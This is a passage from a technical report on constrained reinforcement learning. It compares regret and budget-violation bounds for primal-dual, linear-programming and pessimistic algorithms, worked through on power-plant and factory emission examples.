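A small margin hardly affects the violation bound. It requires a larger C, but B grows in proportion to C, so 2B/C levels off. The regret bound, however, grows with C. So according to the theorem, if the ceiling is high enough, a budget that policies can only just meet reduces the agent's reward more than it increases overspending.

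The published ceiling C may be too low, because the proof requires it to be at least 2λ⋆ and the definition only guarantees that it is at least λ⋆. At the power plant, every policy inside the cap gives a ceiling of exactly 1, which equals λ⋆. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so the inequality does not bound the violation.

The algorithm also fails there. With the price capped at 1, dirty fuel is never worse than clean fuel, so the policy update never shifts probability towards clean fuel. The plant starts by using each fuel half the time, but its allowance for dirty fuel is 30 per cent. Even with every figure known exactly, it would overspend by at least 0.2 in every episode. A ceiling of 2 fixes this, and Efroni and colleagues remark that larger ceilings also work. The correction changes their bounds only by a constant factor.

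### The four algorithms

The table gives the bounds for all four algorithms with a single budget, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with K. It includes the factor A inside E, which follows from the steps of the proofs but is missing from the bounds printed in the paper.

| Algorithm | Main calculation in each episode | Regret | Overspending | Type of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
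| OptCMDP | linear program with about S²AH unknowns | E | E | strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | linear program with about SAH unknowns | E | E | strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | best policy at the current price | E + CH√K | (1 + 1/C)E | weak |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | evaluation of the current policy | E + (1+C)H²√K | (1 + 1/C)E + H²√K | weak |

The two algorithms based on linear programming have better guarantees, because their bounds do not let savings in one episode offset overspending in another, but they need more computation. For a problem the size of Rawat's factory (18 states and 8 actions), with episodes of 100 steps, OptCMDP would have to solve a linear program with 259,200 unknowns in every episode, and OptCMDP-bonus one with 14,400. That is manageable, but the programs soon become impractically large as states are added. Efroni and colleagues analysed the other two algorithms because most algorithms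 in practical use are based on the Lagrangian.

### Reading the bound in tonnes

Suppose the power plant knows every figure exactly, so that E is zero, and the ceiling is 2. Then B is about 5.5√K. The bound on the plant's overspend is also about 5.5√K, because C − λ⋆ = 1.

Suppose the bound on total overspend is 5√K tonnes after K episodes, and the budget is 1 tonne per episode. After 10,000 episodes, the overspend can be at most 500 tonnes, or 5 per cent of the total budget. After a million episodes, it can be at most 5,000 tonnes, or 0.5 per cent. Halving the percentage takes four times as many episodes.

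The bound does not restrict when the overspending happens. It applies at every point in the run, but it depends on K, the planned number of episodes, rather than the number completed so far. In a run of a million episodes, the agent could emit 2 tonnes, twice its budget, in each of the first 5,000 episodes and still be within the 5,000-tonne limit on overspending. An operator who stopped the run at that point would have had no useful guarantee.

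These totals are sums of expected costs, and actual emissions vary randomly around them. Over many episodes, the random differences largely cancel, and with high probability their sum is at most of order H√K. Total actual emissions therefore also satisfy a square-root bound, with a larger constant. The theorem itself also holds only with high probability, because the agent's data can be unrepresentative.

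A constant of 5 is very small for a problem in which the agent has to learn the model. In the factory example, demand switches at random, so at least two states can follow an action and N is at least 2. If N = 2, each episode lasts 100 steps and costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 per step, E is about 170,000√K. But the factory can't overspend by more than 100 in an episode, so the bound only improves on this trivial limit when K exceeds SANH², which is 2.88 million episodes. It would take about 29 billion episodes for the bound to guarantee an average overspend below 1 per cent of the maximum. Both figures ignore the numerical constants and logarithms, which would increase them.

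For shorter runs, the agent could overspend as much as is physically possible in every episode and still be within the theorem's bound. It may overspend less, because the bound has to cover the hardest problem with that many states and actions, and most problems are easier. But an operator can't cite the theorem as evidence that a run of 100,000 episodes in this factory will stay near its budget.

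Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give a primal-dual algorithm that finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, compared with about SANH⁴/ε² from the estimation term E. For the factory with ε = 1, this reduces the number of episodes from 29 billion to 144 million.

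The algorithm recalculates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. It then runs many rounds of policy and price updates on the model before acting. The count does not depend on the Slater margin unless the final policy must never exceed the budget.

Little room remains for improvement. As Liu and colleagues note, learning without a budget already takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case, so a budget with a small tolerance adds almost nothing to that number. They also cite a lower bound on regret of order √(SAH³K) for learning without a budget, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √K on all problems.

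### Too many states to count

A bound that grows with S is useless for a robot whose sensor readings can take infinitely many values. In *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) removed S from the bound by assuming a linear model, in which each transition probability is a weighted sum of known functions. The agent only has to learn the weights, at most d for each step of the episode. For example, the environment might behave like a blend of ten existing simulators in unknown proportions.

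The algorithm, OPDOP, has the same cycle of policy update, price update and optimistic evaluation. It replaces the visit counts with a least-squares fit of the weights, and its bonuses are large where the fit is uncertain. It also mixes a little random choice into each policy before updating it. The price ceiling is 2H/ρ, where ρ is this report's symbol for the margin, which avoids the previous algorithm's problem with its ceiling.

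Ding and colleagues prove that regret and weak violation are both of order dH^2.5 √T, where T = HK is the number of steps. In terms of episodes, this is dH³√K. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it can still be large. With d = 10 and H = 100, it is 10 million times √K, and it improves on the trivial limit only after 10 billion episodes. For a problem as small as the factory, a method that counts visits has a much better guarantee.

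*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. Its regret bound includes a term proportional to 1/ρ².

OPDOP needs to know the right functions in advance. Zhou and colleagues drop this requirement in their study of low-rank models. They describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, that determine what can happen next. The agent has to find the features itself by choosing the best-fitting model from a finite list of candidates, one of which must be correct. (Their setting uses a discount factor in place of a fixed episode length.)

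To learn good features, the agent must try actions that its current policy would avoid, so in round k it explores at random with probability k^(−p), where the designer picks p. The policy it carries out includes these random actions, while the policy it returns in each round does not. The bound for the returned policies is of order K^(1/2+p), which is smallest at p = 0, where it is √K. But with p = 0 the agent explores at random in every round, and the random actions add K^(1−p) to the regret and violation of the policies it carries out. For those policies, the best choice is p = 1/4, which gives a bound of order K^(3/4).

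Emissions from exploratory actions clearly should count toward a carbon budget, since they are as real as any others. Even the slower bound leaves some of them out. Each round in this setting begins by drawing a state that the current policy would visit, and in practice the agent has to run the policy to get there. Zhou and colleagues state that their bounds do not count the whole of these runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the runs average about 100 steps per round.

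### Processes that never reset

A power grid or a data centre runs continuously and doesn't return to a starting state every H steps. For such systems, the natural goal is to maximise average reward per step while keeping average cost per step within the budget. The theorems for this setting also count the costs the agent actually incurs rather than their expected values, though steps under budget still offset steps over it.

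How fast an agent can learn depends on whether it can recover from bad choices. Efficient algorithms with √T bounds have existed for some years for the case where every policy eventually visits every state. Yu, Baek and Lee study a weaker condition, called weakly communicating, in which an agent can always get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. A poor policy may still stay in some of those states forever and never visit the rest. They first had to prove strong duality for this case, because the blending argument from the first section can fail when no fixed policy produces the blend of two policies' visit frequencies. They show that the frequencies no fixed policy can produce all lie on the edge of the possible range, and that leaving them out does not change the optimal value.

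Their primal-dual algorithm has bounds of order T^(2/3) for linear models. It divides the endless run into artificial episodes of H steps and updates the dual variable once per episode. Treating each episode as a separate problem causes an error of constant size, which adds up to about T/H over all episodes. The dual updates add an error of about H√K, as in the proof above, which equals √(HT) because K = T/H. Longer episodes reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal at H = T^(1/3), where both are T^(2/3).

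The table shows how much overspending each rate would allow if its constant were 5 and the budget were 1 per period. A period is an episode, a round or a step, depending on the setting.

| Growth of the bound | After 10,000 periods | After 1,000,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| square root | 5% over budget | 0.5% |
| power 2/3 | 23% | 5% |
| power 3/4 | 50% | 16% |

In September 2026, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) brought the rate down to √T for problems with a finite number of states, using a method without a separately updated price. The method adds the running overspend to the state, so the agent can take it into account when acting. Each further unit of cost then carries a penalty that is zero while the agent is under budget, rises in proportion to the overspend, and stops rising at a fixed maximum.

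Like the price in the ledger rule, this penalty grows with past overspending. But the rule linking penalty to balance never changes, so the agent can plan for the fact that emitting now will raise the penalty on later emissions. A primal-dual agent treats the current price as if it were permanent. The √(HT) loss from changing the price between episodes also disappears.

The drawback is that the algorithm needs a lot of computation, because the agent has to plan for every combination of state and balance. Yu, Bae and Lee put the total on the order of S²AT^(5/2) operations, which is efficient in the theoretical sense because it is polynomial. For a problem with the factory's 18 states and 8 actions, a run of a million steps would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a month on a machine that performs a trillion per second.

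## Savings in one episode offsetting overspending in another

The square-root bounds for primal-dual methods in the previous section are on weak violation, in which each unit the agent saves offsets a unit it overspent. Such a bound can hold even if the agent overspends regularly.

Suppose the power plant alternates between two policies. In odd-numbered episodes it burns dirty fuel with probability 0.6, and in even-numbered episodes it burns only clean fuel. Its expected emissions alternate between 0.6 and 0, which are 0.3 over the cap and 0.3 under it. After every even-numbered episode, its weak violation is zero. Its regret is also zero, because it earns 0.3 per episode on average, as much as the best policy within the cap. On these two measures, it does as well as a plant that burns dirty fuel 30 per cent of the time in every episode, but its strong violation after 1,000 episodes is 150.

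Efroni and colleagues called this effect error cancellation. Because it also affects regret, they defined strong regret, the sum of max(0, V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_k)), which counts only the episodes that earn less than the best policy within the budget. Their linear programming algorithms had √K bounds on both strong measures. They left open whether a primal-dual method could have a sublinear bound on either.

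### Why the policy keeps circling

Müller and colleagues point out that savings in one episode offset overspending in another because the plain primal-dual method's policies oscillate around the solution without getting closer to it. A sharper proof for that method would therefore not have ruled out this offsetting.

The power plant shows why. Let p be the probability of burning dirty fuel, and suppose the plant changes its policy gradually. The policy update raises p while the price λ is below 1, and the price update raises λ while p is above 0.3. The solution is p = 0.3 and λ = 1. One can measure the distance from it with a quantity that Müller and colleagues use in their proofs:

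Φ = KL(π⋆, π) + ½(λ − λ⋆)²

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only if they are the same.

When the step size η is small, each policy update changes the first term by about η(p − 0.3)(1 − λ), and each price update changes the second by about η(p − 0.3)(λ − 1). These changes cancel, so Φ stays constant and the plant circles the solution at a fixed distance. Even a plant that starts with the right policy will leave it if the price starts at zero. Dirty fuel then carries no penalty, so p rises, and the share of time the plant burns dirty fuel keeps swinging between about 3 and 77 per cent.

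The average policy over a full cycle still meets the budget. Each update adds η times the overspend to the Lagrange multiplier, and the multiplier ends the cycle at its starting value, so the overspends must sum to zero, counting savings as negative.

Adjusting the learning rate does not help. In simulations, Müller and colleagues found that a larger rate made the swings faster but no smaller. This fits the calculation above, where η sets how fast the plant moves around the circle but does not affect Φ. A larger step size did shrink the swings in the robot experiments, but there only the price moved faster, whereas Müller and colleagues use a single rate for both the policy and the price.

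### Damping the cycle

Müller and colleagues' solution is to add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and τ is a small weight. Adding terms like this to make an objective better behaved is called regularisation.

The entropy term gives each action a bonus of −τ log π(a|s), which is larger the less often the policy picks that action. This counteracts swings towards one fuel or the other. The squared-price term changes the price update to

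λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_k + η(V_c(π_k) − b)

with the result kept between zero and a ceiling. The price now loses a small fraction of its value in every episode, so old overspending gradually stops counting. With both terms in place, Φ, measured from the solution of the altered problem, shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ητ per episode until only a small error remains. The weaker the regularisation, the longer this takes.

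However, the altered problem has a slightly different solution. The multiplier λ holds steady only when overspending adds as much to it as the decay removes, which means V_c(π) − b = τλ. The plant therefore settles a little above its cap. A larger τ stops the swings sooner but leaves a larger permanent overspend. The plant burns dirty fuel about 40 per cent of the time with τ = 0.1, and about 31 per cent with τ = 0.01.

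The overspend in a late episode has three parts: what remains of the swing, a term of up to τ times the price ceiling, and a term that shrinks as the ceiling rises. The proof needs a high ceiling to cover several budgets at once. In their theorem, Müller and colleagues balance the three parts by setting τ to K^(−1/7) and making the ceiling grow like K^(1/14). Each part is then at most of order K^(−1/14), so the total over K episodes is at most of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The same bound holds for strong regret.

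This was the first sublinear bound on strong violation for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, but it is very weak. To halve the average overspend it allows, an operator would need 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. With a square-root bound, four times as many are enough.

A strong bound limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If strong violation is at most V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. For example, if strong violation over a million episodes is at most 5,000 tonnes, the agent can be 0.1 tonnes or more over budget in at most 50,000 of them, or 5 per cent. A weak bound gives no such limit, since the alternating plant has a weak violation of zero but is 0.3 tonnes over budget in half of its episodes.

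Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on a randomly generated problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, averaging the results over 5 runs. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because a purely random constraint would have been easy to meet. They tried six settings for each method and reported the best. The plain primal-dual method kept violating the constraint, and its oscillations did not fade. With the regularised method, the oscillations died down and the policy approached the best one that met the constraint.

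The plain method did better on the weak measures. Its strong violation had to keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes, because the swings in individual episodes were not getting smaller, even though the total appeared to be levelling off. The regularised method's results depend on settings that Müller and colleagues chose by experiment. With the settings from the theorem, its advantage appears only after many episodes.

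Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, found the same pattern on random problems with 20 states. Their algorithm combines the two regularisation terms with a safety margin. When they removed the regularisation, severe oscillations returned.

### A price that is either on or off

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced both strong bounds to √K without regularisation. The algorithm's Lagrange multiplier takes only two values. After each episode, the algorithm optimistically estimates the current policy's resource use. If the estimate is over the budget, the multiplier is (H+1)/ρ, where H is the episode length and ρ is the Slater margin. Otherwise, the multiplier is zero.

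At the power plant, the high price would be 2/0.3, or about 6.7. While the price is zero, the share of dirty fuel rises slowly. Once it passes 30 per cent, the high price brings it back down in the next update. The price responds without delay because it depends only on the current policy, not on past overspending. The plant therefore exceeds its cap by at most one policy step at a time. With policy steps of order 1/√K, these excesses add up to at most order √K.

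Small policy steps are essential. Jumps of this kind in the dual variable caused trouble in the robot experiments, and a plant that switched fuels outright would still alternate between using only dirty fuel and only clean fuel.

The proof resembles the one for the original √K bound. Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an existing algorithm whose guarantee holds however the rewards change, so the price may jump as often as it likes. That guarantee limits how much the agent's policies lose in total compared with π⋆, at the prices used, to some B of order √K. The price is positive only in episodes that are over budget, so savings never earn a credit. Leaving aside estimation errors, which add further terms of order √K, this gives

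regret + (H+1)/ρ × strong violation ≤ B

In the original proof, the corresponding inequality contained the weak violation. As before, each unit of overspending can raise the reward by at most λ⋆ ≤ H/ρ, so

regret ≥ −(H/ρ) × strong violation

Together, the two inequalities give strong violation ≤ ρB. B is proportional to 1/ρ, so the margin ρ cancels out of this bound, though it remains in the regret bound. The extra 1 in H+1 makes the high multiplier exceed the most reward that overspending can gain.

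To run the algorithm, an operator must know the number of episodes K, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, and the margin ρ. The margin is the hardest to find because it depends on the policy that spends least in an environment the agent has not yet explored. If the operator overestimates ρ, the penalty on spending may be too low to deter overspending. Underestimating ρ is safer, since it only raises the penalty and with it the bound on regret. Müller and colleagues' settings also depend on K and ρ.

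For a problem the size of Rawat's factory, with episodes of 100 steps, the violation bound is about 5 billion × √K before logarithms and numerical constants. It improves on the trivial limit of 100 per episode only after about 2.6 quadrillion episodes, compared with 2.88 million for the estimation term in the weak bound. The theorem shows that a primal-dual method can avoid relying on cancellation, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a run of realistic length.

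### The policy left at the end of training

An operator who trains in a simulator may care only about whether the final policy is within budget, not about overspending during training. A method has last-iterate convergence if its latest policy, rather than an average over all its policies, approaches the best one within the budget. Müller and colleagues' method has this property, unlike the plain method.

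In October 2026, Lu and colleagues proved much faster convergence. They start from dual descent, which finds the best policy for the current price before each change of price. At the power plant without regularisation, this policy jumps from all dirty to all clean at λ = 1. With an entropy term of weight τ, the best share of dirty fuel becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ−1)/τ))

which falls smoothly as the price rises. For τ = 0.01, a price of about 1.0085 makes the plant burn dirty fuel exactly 30 per cent of the time. A fixed price can therefore produce the right policy after all, though it has to be very accurate. If it is too low by 0.001, the share is 32 per cent.

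Finding the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier is slow, so Lu and colleagues also studied a version that updates the policy only once each time the multiplier changes. If the multiplier changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one for the current value. They start with a policy that is already close to the best one for the first value, add a squared-multiplier term like the one above, and finish with a short series of policy updates at the final value.

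The table shows how the number of policy updates grows with the desired accuracy. A policy with accuracy ε earns within about ε of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most about ε.

| Method | Updates needed, up to constants and logarithms | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |
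| Lu and colleagues, best policy for each price | 1/ε² | 4 times |

These figures assume that the agent can calculate the value of each policy exactly, as it could in a known environment. They measure computation and do not limit how much the agent overspends before it reaches the final policy. A last-iterate guarantee is therefore useful for training in simulation, but an agent that learns on real equipment also needs a bound on overspending during training.

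Lu and colleagues compared the version with one update per price against five other methods, including Müller and colleagues', on two small grid problems with 21 and 25 states. It got close to the best reward and to the limit faster than the other methods, and it did not oscillate. They have not yet tried it on large control tasks.

### Which budgets allow offsetting

Weak violation is the right measure when a later saving makes up for an earlier excess. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. For a plant under an annual carbon cap, only the year's total counts, so a tonne saved this week can offset an extra tonne emitted last week. Penalising the plant for each week above the average would reduce its profit without lowering its annual emissions.

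However, the saving has to come in the same year as the overspending. With gradual updates and a step size of 0.01, even a small swing at the power plant takes about 1,400 episodes, or 26 years if each episode is a week. The plant could exceed its annual cap many years in a row while the weak violation over the whole run stayed modest. An operator should therefore calculate weak violation separately for each year. A larger step size does help here, because the swings are just as large but more of them fit into a year and cancel out before it ends.

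Weak violation is also easier to check. An operator can estimate it from meter readings, because random differences largely cancel over many episodes. Strong violation cannot be estimated by adding up the readings above the cap. A plant with exactly the right policy burns dirty fuel in 30 per cent of its episodes and emits 0.7 more than the cap each time. These excesses average 0.21 per episode, but the plant's strong violation is zero because its expected emissions never exceed the cap. To measure strong violation, the operator has to estimate each policy's expected emissions.

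Offsetting makes no sense for an hourly limit on power use, because using less power tonight does not undo the damage from an overload this afternoon. Zuo and colleagues give the example of power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress.

Even strong violation can miss such an overload. If an episode lasts a day, V_c adds up the power used in all 24 hours, so a quiet night can offset an overload. The designer can prevent this by defining each step's cost as the amount by which that hour's use exceeds the limit. But then the cost is never negative, so no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero. The Slater margin is therefore zero, and the large Lagrange multiplier in Stradi and colleagues' algorithm becomes infinite. Allowing a total excess of 0.01 per day would give a margin of at most 0.01 and a multiplier of at least 2,500.

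Two newer algorithms have √K bounds on strong violation without needing a Slater margin. The one in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. In every episode, it solves an optimisation problem over the visit frequencies that meet the budget according to its optimistic estimates. This takes more computation than updating a multiplier. The bound on strong violation applies when costs come from a fixed distribution.

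*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) keeps the dual variable, which sets the weight on spending, but changes the running total that determines it. Estimated overspending adds to the total, savings do not reduce it, and the algorithm subtracts a small correction in each episode. The dual variable rises exponentially with the total and affects the policy update only if the latest policy seems to be over budget. After every episode, however, the agent must see the full reward and cost functions, including the values for actions it did not take. This is realistic if both follow known formulas, such as an electricity tariff and a load limit, but not if the agent has to discover costs by trial and error.

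A bound on strong violation is still not enough when harm is irreversible. Zuo and colleagues give the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches of a limit may injure the patient permanently. Strong violation counts one breach of 100 units the same as 100 breaches of one unit, although the single breach may be far more dangerous. A √K bound also allows the number of serious breaches to keep growing for as long as the system learns.

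## Learning with zero or bounded overspending

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent can do better than the square-root bounds on overspending. The improvement depends on what the operator knows at the start. If the operator has a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget, the agent can keep its expected cost within the budget in every episode. If the operator knows only that such a policy exists and how far below the budget it stays, the agent can keep its total overspend below a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the run. Both results hold with high probability, and regret still grows like √K.

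### Pessimism about cost

OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues' algorithm for an operator who has a safe policy, is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs. It adds a bonus to every estimated cost, whereas the optimistic algorithms subtract one.

Suppose the power plant's dirty fuel emits 0.6, but all that is known at first is that no fuel emits more than 1. An optimistic algorithm would start by having the plant burn the dirty fuel every time. A pessimistic algorithm uses the upper limit of 1, so the plant burns the dirty fuel 30 per cent of the time. Once the data rule out emissions above 0.7, the pessimistic algorithm can raise that share to 43 per cent, and the share approaches the correct 50 per cent from below.

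In each episode, OptPess-LP uses a linear program to pick the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With high probability, true costs never exceed the pessimistic estimates, so the chosen policy is within budget in expectation. Early on, the estimates may be so uncertain that no policy qualifies. The agent therefore runs the known safe policy π₀ until the pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget.

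Pessimism could prevent the agent from ever finding the best policy π⋆, which may use the whole budget and so appear to exceed it for a long time. But a policy that chooses randomly between π⋆ and π₀ before each episode stays within the budget even under pessimistic estimates, provided it chooses π₀ often enough. Liu and colleagues make the reward bonus large enough that the estimated reward of this mixture is at least the true reward of π⋆. This requires multiplying the bonus by about H/ρ₀, where ρ₀ is how far π₀'s spending falls below the budget. The same factor appears in the regret, which is of order (H³/ρ₀)√(S³AK) plus a term that does not grow with K.

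That extra term can be large because it covers the episodes in which the agent only runs π₀. In Rawat's factory, making nothing is a safe policy. With episodes of 100 steps and costs rescaled to at most 1 per step, the cap is about 17 per episode, so making nothing has a margin of about 17. The theorem's bound is then about 270 billion episodes of making nothing, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The true number is probably far smaller, but the theorem does not prove this.

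OptPess-LP has no price at all, so this guarantee does not come from a primal-dual method.

### How good the known policy has to be

Operators often have a safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits for a self-driving car. It also shows that the operator need not know the policy's cost, because the agent can estimate it conservatively without exceeding the cost limit. For linear models, the algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) needs to fall back on the safe policy in only a logarithmic number of episodes.

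If the known policy barely meets the budget, it leaves little room to explore, even if other policies spend much less. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) therefore treats the known policy's margin ρ₀ separately from the Slater margin ρ, the largest margin that any policy achieves. The algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then uses it as the fallback.

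To stay within budget during the search, the agent tosses a weighted coin before each episode. If a candidate policy has a pessimistic cost w above the budget b, the agent runs the fallback with probability

(w − b) / (w − b + ρ₀)

and the candidate otherwise. At the power plant, a candidate that might emit 1 gets 30 per cent of the episodes if the fallback emits nothing. If the fallback emits 0.29, the candidate gets only 1.4 per cent.

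The expected cost is within the budget only when averaged over the coin toss. If the toss selects the candidate, the plant may run an entire episode with an expected cost of more than three times the budget.

Ignoring factors other than K and the margins, the regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(ρ₀ρ), while the earlier bounds contained √K/ρ₀. With a million episodes, ρ₀ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the expression falls from 100,000 to 11,000. Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors if it must stay within budget in every episode and rewards may change arbitrarily.

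The term 1/(ρ₀ρ) comes from the case where an agent faces two rewarding actions, only one of which is safe. Telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² tries. Until the agent knows which one is safe, it can try them in only about a fraction ρ₀/ρ of its episodes, so finding the safe one takes about 1/(ρ₀ρ) episodes. As ρ₀ approaches zero, safe exploration becomes impossible.

### Training against a tighter budget

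A primal-dual method can reduce overspending with a simpler device. The operator sets the budget in the algorithm to b − κ instead of b, for some small κ. Suppose the method's weak violation, measured against the budget it trains on, is at most B√K. Measured against the real budget, it is then at most

B√K − κK

With κ = B/√K, this is zero. The slack absorbs all the overspending that the square-root bound permits.

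The tighter budget also costs some reward. To bound the loss, consider a policy that follows the most frugal policy π₀ with probability κ/ρ and π⋆ otherwise. Its expected cost is at most

(1 − κ/ρ) b + (κ/ρ)(b − ρ) = b − κ

so it meets the tighter budget. It earns less than π⋆ only when it follows π₀, so it loses at most κH/ρ per episode. Over K episodes, the loss is at most BH√K/ρ, and regret keeps its square-root rate. The tightening must stay well below ρ, however. Otherwise the tighter budget has almost no margin of its own, and the bound on the price breaks down.

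For the original power plant, with all figures known and a price ceiling of 2, B was about 5.5. A run of 10,000 episodes needs κ = 0.055, which lowers the cap from 0.3 to 0.245. The plant gives up 550 of the 3,000 units it could have earned, or 18 per cent. In a run of a million episodes, it gives up 1.8 per cent. In a run of fewer than about 340 episodes, κ would be larger than the 0.3 cap.

The total is guaranteed to be within budget only at the end of the run. Halfway through the 10,000 episodes, the plant could still be 275 units over budget.

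Tightening the cap loses much more reward when the margin is small. Suppose a plant has a standard fuel that emits exactly 0.3 and earns 1, and a clean fuel that emits ρ less and earns nothing. If the cap is tightened by κ, the plant must burn clean fuel in a fraction κ/ρ of its episodes. A κ of 5.5/√K is enough here too, since a small margin hardly affects the violation bound.

| Margin ρ | Reward lost in a run of a million episodes | Episodes needed to keep the loss to 5% |
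|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 130,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.2 million |
| 0.01 | 55% | 120 million |
| 0.001 | no policy meets the tighter cap | 12 billion |

Dividing the margin by ten multiplies the number of episodes by a hundred.

### A pessimistic price update

OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues' algorithm for an operator without a safe policy, builds the tightening into the price. It keeps a running total Y, which starts at zero and changes after each episode:

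Y_{k+1} = max(0, Y_k + estimated V_c(π_k) − b + κ_k)

The multiplier on resource use in episode k is Y_k / (ρ₀H√k), where ρ₀ is now a margin that the operator knows some policy achieves. The agent runs the policy that it estimates is best under this multiplier. The update adds κ_k to each episode's estimated resource use, so the multiplier rises sooner than under the ordinary update. Up to logarithmic factors, κ_k shrinks like 1/√k, so the effective budget is tight at first and loosens as the agent learns.

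The cost estimates are optimistic, unlike those in OptPess-LP. All the pessimism comes from κ_k, which must offset both this optimism and the slow adjustment of the dual variable.

By the ledger rule, the total estimated overspend is at most Y_{K+1} minus the sum of the κ_k. The true overspend also includes the estimation error, which is at most about 8G√K, where G is H²√(S³A) times the square root of a logarithm. Y grows no faster than 4H²√K, which is less than 2G√K. Liu and colleagues chose κ_k so that its sum is at least about 10G√K, which cancels the square-root terms and leaves only a constant.

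This constant comes from the early episodes, when κ_k is more than half of ρ₀ and there may be no policy that meets the tightened budget. For the factory, with a margin of 17 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the published formula for κ_k makes this period about 80 trillion episodes long. The constant allows the maximum possible overspending in every one of these episodes. Even for the power plant, with one state and two actions, the period is about 43,000 episodes long.

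An agent would probably not overspend that much. A large κ_k quickly raises the dual variable, which penalizes spending, so once the agent has learned how much of the resource its actions use, it is more likely to underspend than overspend. But the theorem does not rule out heavy overspending in runs of realistic length.

The constant also limits only weak violation. According to Zuo and Stradi, a 2025 algorithm called CV-OPS limits even strong violation to a constant, without needing a known safe policy. This second constant is of order 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the margin. Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 for a margin of 0.1 and 100 million for a margin of 0.01.

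Li and colleagues proved the same two guarantees in October 2026 for agents with several objectives. Violation is zero if the agent knows a safe policy, and total violation is bounded by a constant if it does not.

### The price of allowing no violation

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) uses a tightened budget in Triple-Q, an algorithm that doesn't estimate transition probabilities. Triple-Q keeps one table of Q-values for reward, another for the constrained quantity, and a running total that sets the weight of the constrained quantity relative to reward. It updates this total only once every K^0.6 episodes, so the Q-values have time to adjust to each new weight.

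Because Triple-Q learns more slowly than a method with a model, its tightening has to shrink more slowly too, like K^(−0.2), and its regret grows like K^0.8. The theorem requires K to be large enough for the tightening to be at most half the margin. For the power plant, that takes about 10⁴⁰ episodes.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) presented an algorithm that needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best reward. They put the figure for Triple-Q, an earlier algorithm, at order 1/ε⁵. Halving ε therefore takes 4 times as many samples instead of 32. However, their algorithm needs a simulator that can show the outcome of any action in any state.

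Bai and colleagues also tested the tightening on a small queue with limits on how it admits and serves customers, averaging the results over 100 runs. Without the tightening, the constraint values settled slightly outside the limit. Adding it brought them within the limit, and the reward was similar.

In 2026, Liu, Li and Yang removed the need for a simulator. Their primal-dual algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε, and about SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) if it may not exceed it at all. The extra factor of (H/ρ)² comes from tightening the budget. Tightening it by κ can reduce the reward by κH/ρ, so κ must be no larger than about ερ/H to keep the loss below ε. The agent then has to know its spending to that accuracy, and replacing ε with ερ/H in the first formula gives the second.

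For the factory with ε = 1, this raises the number of episodes from 144 million to about 4.8 billion. With a margin of 1 instead of 17, the number would be 1.4 trillion.

No algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved a matching lower bound for agents with a simulator. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look over budget, and the best remaining policy may earn much less. Liu, Li and Yang point out that the bound also applies without a simulator, because an agent with a simulator can always use it to generate ordinary episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same dependence on 1/(ε²ρ²) for processes that never reset.

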